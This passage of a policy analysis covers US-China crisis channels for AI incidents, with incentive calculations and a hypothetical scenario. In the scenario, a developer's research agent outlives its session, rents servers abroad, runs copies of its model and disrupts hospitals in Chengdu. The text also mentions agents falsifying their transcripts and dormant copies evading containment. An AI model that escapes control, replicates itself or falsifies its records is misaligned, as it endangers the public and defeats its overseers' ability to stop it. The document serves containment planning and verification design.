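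Repetition can change the result. Suppose both countries expect to face this choice again, and the exchange ends for good if either is caught staying silent. A country that stays silent then gains 4 once and loses 12 in every later round, so warning is the better policy if the chance of another round is at least 25%. This assumes the other side always finds out. If it finds out only one time in five, the chance has to be at least 62.5%. Independent evidence, such as records kept by cloud providers, therefore makes promises to warn more credible, even if officials rarely consult it.

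Reciprocity works less well if one side does most of the warning. With these numbers, a country breaks even if it sends four warnings for every one it receives, and loses if it sends more. The US government might expect to be in this position, because so many of the known incidents involve American companies.

Reducing what the sender loses by warning may help more than any promise. If a short form cuts that loss from 10 to 4, a sender acting only in its own interest would warn whenever it put the probability of danger above 20%, close to the joint threshold of about 17%. But if Beijing expected Washington to cite its warnings as grounds for new chip controls, its loss might rise to 20 or more, and it would have no selfish reason to warn even when it was certain of the danger.

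In a real incident nobody would know *p*, and some of the engineers estimating it would want to avoid causing a diplomatic incident, which could bias their estimates. The calculation is therefore better suited to setting a threshold in advance than to guiding a duty officer's decision during an incident.

### Disagreements over the scope of the talks

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, take the modest position. They want technical experts from both governments to meet often and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without negotiating anything. They object to McGuire's goal of agreements that would place some constraints on both countries' AI, because that would turn the talks into arms control. They also think Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines goes beyond what the next phase can achieve, though red lines might come later,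 after the two countries gradually build confidence.

They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure sensible, whether or not the other did the same. Their model is the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, in which the two leaders jointly stated that humans should stay in control, something each side already wanted.

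Parallel action should work well for testing models before release, because testing mostly benefits the country that does it. It works less well for warnings, because a government will often have to send one when it expects to lose more than it gains by doing so. In the illustration, those are the warnings between 21% and 50%, and they depend on the other side doing the same. According to an article in China-US Focus from around the time of the Geneva talks, even matching statements by the two governments would be hard to verify or enforce.

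MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the exchange might include a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. Their earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), endorsed Chan's call for official channels and limited sharing of information about incidents. Their position is close to that of Elmgren and Koh, who also want a voluntary arrangement.

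The Center for American Progress wanted much more from the September talks. Besides an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, it proposed a working group on slowing the pace of AI development, a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a statement by both presidents. It mainly argues that a warning system does not give anyone enough time to learn how to control more advanced models. It says the two countries do not have to trust each other to discuss this, because each has reason to fear what an uncontrolled system could do. The Communist Party, for example, has reason to fear nationwide chaos caused by a model that an American company released in a hurry.

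Bessent had already rejected a pause on 8 September, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank replies that this objection assumes China will refuse, and that nobody will know until someone asks.

The argument about time is serious, and a warning channel doesn't address it. But tying warnings to a slowdown could make them harder to get. If each warning also counted as evidence for slowing the sender's own companies, each side would be much more reluctant to send one. The same problem affects another of the think tank's proposals, that the two sides define a "genuine security threat" serious enough to require slowing down. That definition would be too strict a threshold for warnings, which should start well before anyone is considering slowing down.

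Chinese state television used the phrase in a post widely read as setting out Beijing's conditions for the talks. The broadcaster asked for a clear line between genuine security threats and technological competition, and said that any rules the United States proposed must bind American companies equally.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes a similar demand. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports her view that China could exchange methods for reporting incidents and evaluating models, but would not accept being put in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She would limit cooperation to high-risk subjects, including loss of control and early-warning mechanisms. She also thinks global AI governance must include developing countries. Elmgren and Koh would start with two countries to keep coordination simple, and leave the channel open for others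 to join later.

Xiao puts part of the responsibility on Beijing, which has asked for substantive technical talks but has not publicly set out its own agenda. As a result, the United States has shaped much of the discussion. She would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and let them develop into something more formal. Neither side would first have to accept the other's definitions.

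A warning rule worded the same way for both countries may still burden one more than the other. Bessent spoke of warnings about incidents involving a country's own models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so under that rule Beijing might owe a warning about a copy running in California, which it would have no means of detecting. As with the duty to stop a system, it would be fairer to make the country where the computers are located responsible. Chinese drafters would probably spot this problem sooner than American ones, which is a practical reason to let both sides write the text.

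Some American politicians doubt that there should be a channel. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner and that a channel would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Senator James Lankford supported the administration's approach because both countries will face threats from the technology. The form above would address part of Blumenthal's concern, since an account name and a server address reveal little intellectual property, but it would not help if Beijing used follow-up questions to learn more.

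A poll by Kimmel gives some idea of which subjects might survive these disputes. He asked seven former US officials and six participants in Track II talks to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were AI help with making weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, misuse by non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The sample was small and drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals, but the former officials had taken part in such talks.

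Loss of control is not among Kimmel's leading topics, but talks on misuse by non-state actors could lead to rules for it. If a criminal's AI agent attacked a port, the government receiving the warning would need to know which accounts the agent was using, which systems it had reached and whether it was still running. It would need the same facts if nobody controlled the agent, so officials could reuse most of a warning form agreed for misuse.

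## A worked scenario: an AI agent running on servers in both countries

This emergency is hypothetical, though many of its parts come from real incidents. A US developer's research agent has rented servers in Virginia, in the Chinese province of Guizhou and in Malaysia, which stands in for any third country. It has disrupted a hospital network in the Chinese city of Chengdu. The developer has never published the parameters of the agent's model. No official ordered this, but nobody in Beijing can know that at first.

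### Hours 0 to 6: the hospitals

At 3 a.m. on a Saturday in Chengdu, which is Friday afternoon in Washington, six hospitals that share a network lose access to patient records and prescriptions. Staff switch to paper and send ambulances elsewhere. Technicians find an unfamiliar program using a supplier's account and taking up nearly all the servers' capacity. It has been exchanging data with a rented server in Guizhou and another in Malaysia.

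The hospitals' managers decide within two hours whether to disconnect the network, and they report to the regulator and the police. Officials know what has failed but not who is behind it. Criminals would normally have asked for money by now, and nobody has. The program's notes to itself are in English, so officials could reasonably suspect an American intelligence service.

Measurable harm is one sign of level 4 out of 5 on IST's scale, so the incident would rank near the top from the first hour. But the scale only helps once somebody recognises that an AI system is involved, and nobody in Chengdu has.

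At this stage, an agreed procedure would mainly let Beijing send Washington the account name and two server addresses and ask, without accusing anyone, whether any American company recognises them. Without a procedure, Chinese officials would more likely keep quiet while their own intelligence services investigated.

### Hours 6 to 18: the developer

On Friday night a cloud provider in Virginia asks the developer about an account with an unusually large bill. None of the developer's staff remember opening it. Engineers trace the account to an agent they had asked to study medical supply shortages, in a run they thought had ended two days earlier. The same account is paying for the servers in Guizhou and Malaysia. The engineers don't know about the hospitals, because China has announced nothing.

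The decision now falls to the developer's head of security, who cancels the agent's passwords and its access to the company's model at hour 12. The servers in Virginia stop, but those in Guizhou and Malaysia carry on. The engineers conclude that the agent no longer depends on the company's computers and must be running on a copy of the model's parameters. The case had resembled the Hugging Face attack, but it is now much closer to loss of control in the strict sense, because no single company or government can end it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, and this agent had two days to do so.

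The company calls the US government at hour 13, far sooner than any state law requires. The duty officer thinks the American model may have escaped to the Chinese server, or someone in China may have stolen it. Theft is the more familiar explanation after this year's accusations of industrial-scale copying. An intelligence agency might prefer to watch the server in secret. Both governments now have grounds to suspect the other of a hostile act, with only half of the evidence each.

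An agreed procedure would set a deadline and a threshold that this case clearly meets, and name an office to call. If Beijing's question had arrived at hour 5, the duty officer could have matched the account name within minutes of hearing from the company.

### Hours 18 to 30: the message

At hour 18 Washington sends a warning with the server addresses, saying that an American company's agent is out of control and that no government agency ordered its actions. EconoTimes noted in November that public statements did not cover what happens after an alert, so Beijing has to improvise. Meanwhile a patient has died during a transfer between hospitals, and the story has spread widely on Chinese social media. The internet regulator wants to stop the Guizhou server, the state security ministry wants to study it, and the armed forces want to know whether more attacks are coming. China's leaders have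 to decide whether they are dealing with an accident.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how American officials would approach a similar decision. It describes four runs of a crisis exercise at RAND, a US research institute. Participants played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

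Their advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI agent, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They thought these responses were mutually exclusive, because a government can hardly mobilise against a rival while asking for its help. In all four runs, they wished a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI had been set up well before the crisis.

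The exercise is limited evidence. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, all of them played Americans, and the designers built the story around loss of control. But Chinese officials would probably face much the same dilemma.

### Why Beijing may not believe a bare message

Suppose Chinese officials put the chance of an accident at 30% before they hear from Washington. They think the United States would call the incident an accident in 90% of real accidents, but also in 60% of attacks, since an attacker has good reason to lie.

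In a hypothetical set of 100 such incidents, 30 are accidents and 70 are attacks. Washington sends the message in 27 of the accidents and 42 of the attacks, so Beijing would receive 69 messages, of which 27 were true. The message would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance that an incident is an accident from 30% to only 39%.

Now suppose Washington can offer evidence that would be available in 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. It would turn up in 27 of the accidents and 7 of the attacks, so the estimate rises to 27 out of 34, or 79%. In general, if *a* is the probability of receiving something after an accident and *b* the probability of receiving it after an attack, the new estimate is

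0.3*a* / (0.3*a* + 0.7*b*).

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. It is 1.5 for the message and 9 for the evidence. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| What happens | Probability after an accident | Probability after an attack | New estimate of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington calls it an accident | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Washington sends no such message | 10% | 40% | 10% |
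| Washington supplies good evidence | 90% | 10% | 79% |
| Washington supplies evidence that attackers can often fake | 90% | 45% | 46% |
| Washington cannot supply the expected evidence | 10% | 90% | 5% |

A bare message is still worth sending, because silence would cut the estimate to 10%. The message would be more credible if lying were riskier. For example, if the United States expected Beijing to discover the lie and stop trusting the channel, it might send a false message in only 20% of attacks, and a message would then raise the estimate to 66%.

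Once the two governments agree on what counts as good evidence, an honest sender who can't produce it will look guilty, even if the logs are missing only because an engineer shut down a server in a hurry. The rules should therefore allow a day or two before anyone draws conclusions from missing evidence.

These percentages are illustrative, and no leader will work through the formula during a crisis. The formula is still useful for choosing evidence in advance, because negotiators tend to ask what an innocent government could show, but they should also ask how often a guilty one could show the same thing.

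### Evidence that gives away few secrets

#### Logs

The most convincing records are those neither the agent nor its developer could have edited. The cloud providers in Virginia and Malaysia have such records, which show when the account rented each server and how it paid. These records contain no trade secrets about the model, though they reveal how much computing power a customer uses.

The developer's own logs would be better evidence of intent, because they contain the task the engineers set. But Beijing would suspect the company of rewriting them, and agents have falsified their own transcripts before. The developer could partly address this by calculating a digital fingerprint of each section of its logs every day and depositing it with an outside body. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. After an incident, the developer could release only the sections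 about this agent, and Beijing could check them against the codes. A match would prove that nobody had rewritten those sections since the deposit. The original entries could still be false, but an attacker would have had to prepare the false story before the attack.

#### Other victims

An agent looking for data on medical supplies would probably have tried American and Malaysian hospitals too. Reports of similar trouble at American hospitals from before Beijing's question arrived would be quite strong evidence against a deliberate American attack, since few governments would disrupt their own hospitals to disguise one. Washington could share the times and identifying traces without naming the hospitals.

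#### Joint tests

Engineers could give the same model the same task in a sealed environment and see whether it again rents servers and enters hospital networks. They would have to repeat the test many times, because an agent does not always behave the same way. The developer could use a method both sides had approved and report only how often the model did this. If it did, the test would show that the model can act this way without being told to, but would not rule out that someone had told it to in the actual incident.

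Such tests would take too long to help much in the first 72 hours, and officials should agree on the methods beforehand. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that Bessent planned exchanges on evaluating advanced models before release, which could include agreeing on these methods. There is little to compare yet. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

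#### Third parties

METR's work at OpenAI showed that outsiders can read sensitive records on a company's premises and publish only their findings. Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American organisation's word alone, but it might accept a small panel that included a Chinese expert and one from a third country. The panel could answer a few agreed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the task mentioned Chinese hospitals and whether the company's alarm came before China's question. The Malaysian cloud provider, also a third party, already has some of the evidence.

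No panel could certify that no American intelligence agency was involved in the incident, because no agency would open its files. Evidence from the company can make an attack look much less likely, but some doubt will remain.

### Hours 30 to 48: stopping the remaining copies

China can start containment before it believes the American account. The players in the RAND exercise looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating potentially compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Stopping the Guizhou server is a step of this kind. The table lists the main options in general terms.

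| Option | What it achieves | Main costs | Limits in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw accounts and model access | Ends runs that depend on the developer | Interrupts the company's own work and perhaps some customers | Copies of the model carry on |
| Suspend computing services | Stops the servers on which a copy runs | Other customers may lose service, and some may sue | Providers in every country must act at about the same time |
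| Isolate networks | Keeps the agent out of the hospitals | Hospitals lose shared records, test results and remote care | The agent can continue elsewhere |
| Patch the software | Closes the flaw that let the agent in | Testing takes time, and medical equipment may have to stop | A program already inside stays there |
| Shut down much of the internet | Slows spread and coordination between regions | Payments, public safety and industry suffer, and responders may lose their own communications | Probably incomplete |

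Withdrawing access has not completely stopped the agent, and the hospitals are already offline. That leaves the servers in Guizhou and Malaysia. In Gruetzemacher's framework this is a Class 1 incident, for which responders close particular computing clusters or cloud regions and cut network connections. His Class 2 measures, which include shutting down power and production, would be far out of proportion here. They could cut off medical care, food and water for billions of people, so he would reserve them for cases in which humanity is about to lose power over its own future.

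Gruetzemacher also thinks incidents that spread beyond one data centre will rarely stop at two or three. If he's right, a real emergency is likely to be harder to handle than the one in this scenario.

Nobody yet knows whether the agent would resist, so responders can't tell whether automatic circuit-breakers will be enough. Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to leave systems disconnected if they fail. That is sensible for the agent's accounts but hard on the shops and clinics that rent space in the same cluster. A fair compromise would let the suspension of the shops and clinics lapse after a few hours unless an official renews it, and keep the agent's accounts closed until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

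The Chinese regulator can order the Guizhou provider to act, but neither government can give that order in Malaysia. The provider there may receive conflicting requests, an American one to delete the copy and a Chinese one to stop the server and preserve everything. If the provider waits for its lawyers, the agent may rent more servers. Each government may also think the delay is deliberate. The United States may suspect that China is copying the model, and China may suspect that the United States is letting the agent finish its work. An agreed procedure would provide one joint request, a common time for the suspensions and a rule to preserve records before deleting anything.

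#### Why a wider shutdown is a poor option

Some officials would probably ask whether they could cut the network. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined that question for a far worse emergency, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He chose to evaluate options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

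The internet cannot be shut down from a single point. Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer considers that system an easier target than the networks that route traffic. But shutting it down would take about a day to have its full effect, and might hinder people more than it would hinder a capable AI system. Physically disconnecting the whole internet looks infeasible because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables.

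Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics. Other nuclear powers would mistake this for a first strike unless they were credibly told its purpose, and the effect on the AI would still be uncertain. His remaining idea is to release specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Such programs are speculative and might themselves escape control. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should coordinate and plan before a crisis.

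In the Chengdu case, a wide shutdown would be worse than the problem, since it would disrupt many other hospitals the way the agent disrupted six. Preparing the hospitals is more useful. If the six hospitals can work on paper for a week, officials in both capitals have more time. Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders will authorise drastic measures more readily if they know that essential services can continue.

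### Hours 48 to 72: lifting the measures

By hour 48 the providers in Guizhou and Malaysia have stopped the servers, and for ten hours nobody has seen any activity. The hospitals want to reconnect, and Chinese health officials and the internet regulator have to decide whether that is safe.

They know about three groups of servers but can't be sure there isn't a fourth. Gruetzemacher warns that a system working against its operators could leave dormant copies behind. Replacing all the equipment would give near certainty, but nobody would do that for an incident of this size. He suggests a more practical step, restarting systems in a safe mode for diagnosis. An agreed procedure could make this a test for lifting the measures. Both countries would search for the same traces, the hospitals would repair the flaw, and one hospital would reconnect a day before the others.

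The stopped server in Guizhou raises a harder problem, because it holds a working copy of an unreleased American model. Beijing can fairly call the copy evidence of what disrupted its hospitals. Washington will want China to delete it, and will call it stolen property if China refuses. But even if China agrees, the Americans cannot verify that no other copies remain, because anyone with access to the server could have copied the files first. A captured military drone creates a similar dispute, but its owner can tell whether it has been returned.

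The procedure could require the cloud provider to hold the sealed server for a fixed period, let experts from both sides read its activity records but not the model's parameters, and then delete the model in front of them. China could still cheat, so the developer should assume that the model has been copied.

This also affects the decision at hour 13. If Washington sent a warning with the server's address, it would be telling Beijing where to find a very valuable file. Officials may therefore delay the warning while they look for a way to delete the copy remotely, which would mean breaking into a computer in China when China already suspects an American attack. Agreeing beforehand on how to handle the copy would weaken this temptation, even if neither side fully trusted the terms.

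### The same emergency in reverse

Now suppose the agent belongs to a Chinese company and the hospitals are in Ohio. Some steps become easier. Beijing can get a report and order the company to end the run within hours. In the United States, hospitals, reporters and members of Congress would be talking about the incident the same day.

Beijing's authority over Chinese companies helps with containment but makes its denial harder for Americans to believe, because they may assume that a Chinese company does what the state wants. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that China has no guardrails, except that "whatever President Xi says goes". An official who believed that would find it hard to accept that nobody in the government had known about the agent. In the RAND exercise, blaming China led players to military options, so the American reaction might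 well be more dangerous in this version.

A small real case suggests what explanations are likely. In October 2026 security researchers reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese technology company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Khaleej Times reports that Tencent's AI division acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said its review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. The division added that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models. This may all be true, but outsiders had only Tencent's word for it, and the explanation involved both Tencent, which ran the agents, and the companies whose models they used.

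A Chinese developer would also have reasons to stay quiet. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". The servers in Malaysia would add to the fear, because the November chip controls extend to overseas data centres and reporting the agent's location might reveal the developer's access to restricted chips. A promise not to use warnings to enforce export controls would matter more for Chinese warnings than for American ones.

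On the American side, containment would start more slowly, since the provider in Virginia would probably wait for a court order.

### If the model is open-weight

If the agent in either version ran on an open-weight model, the developer could not cut off the agent's access to the model. It would also have no logs of the run unless it had launched the agent itself. Identifying the model would no longer help show who launched the agent, because a student in Brazil could have done so as easily as the developer.

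Searching for copies of the model would not help much either, since thousands of people would be running the same one lawfully. Responders would have to look for this agent's accounts, payments and connections. Nobody could promise to remove every copy of a published model, so containment would instead aim to end these particular runs and repair the flaw they used, even though someone could start a similar agent the next day.

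The evidence in the 79% example would have to come from somewhere else. The developer and both governments could truthfully deny involvement, but none of their records would show who had given the agent its task. The best remaining source would be the cloud provider's customer records, but a stolen payment card would make those much less useful. Beijing or Washington might have to leave the cause open for weeks. A procedure for open-weight models should therefore let both sides keep cooperating on containment in the meantime.

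Because the weights are open, the owner of the server in Guizhou could have downloaded everything on it, so the two governments would at least have no reason to fight over the copy.

### Alone, in parallel or inside the other's systems

The steps in the scenario differ in how much the two governments need from each other.

- Each side can do a good deal alone. The developer ends its runs and cancels passwords. The hospitals disconnect, repair the flaw and switch to paper. Each government preserves its own records and can send a message or a question.
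- Other steps work only if both governments take them in parallel. They have providers on their own territory stop the agent's servers at the same time, search for the same traces, send Malaysia the same request, and tell their armed forces that this may be an accident.
- A few steps need access to the other's systems. American engineers might examine the server in Guizhou, Chinese investigators might read the developer's original logs, or each side might watch the other delete copies.

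It seems very unlikely, for political reasons, that either government would let the other's experts into a data centre. Chan thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. The Shenzhen summit did little to change that. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new chip controls that same week. Sympathy for the patients might make some officials more willing to cooperate, but a death in Chengdu could just as easily make working with Americans unacceptable.

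Parallel action may be enough. In the scenario, the last copies stopped because providers shut down servers in their own countries, without any American touching a machine in Guizhou or any Chinese official entering the developer's offices. The two governments needed to time the shutdowns well and share a list of addresses, which they could do without trusting each other very much.

This reply mostly succeeds for containment, because each side can see from outside whether the other has acted. Once the provider in Guizhou stops the server, the developer's engineers can confirm within seconds that it no longer responds. Parallel action works less well when the other side can't see the result. Washington can't see whether China has kept a copy of the model, and Beijing has no way to see who gave the agent its task.

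The two governments can narrow that gap by sending material out instead of letting visitors in. A few log sections with their fingerprints, a list of traces and a panel's yes or no would have covered most of what Beijing needed. They would not be enough if a copy of the agent kept returning on the hospitals' machines. The developer's engineers would then be the people best able to recognise and stop it, and Chinese officials would have to choose between describing the problem to them over a video link and giving them supervised access. Remote advice requires much less of either government, and negotiators could include it in a procedure as an option the affected country may refuse.
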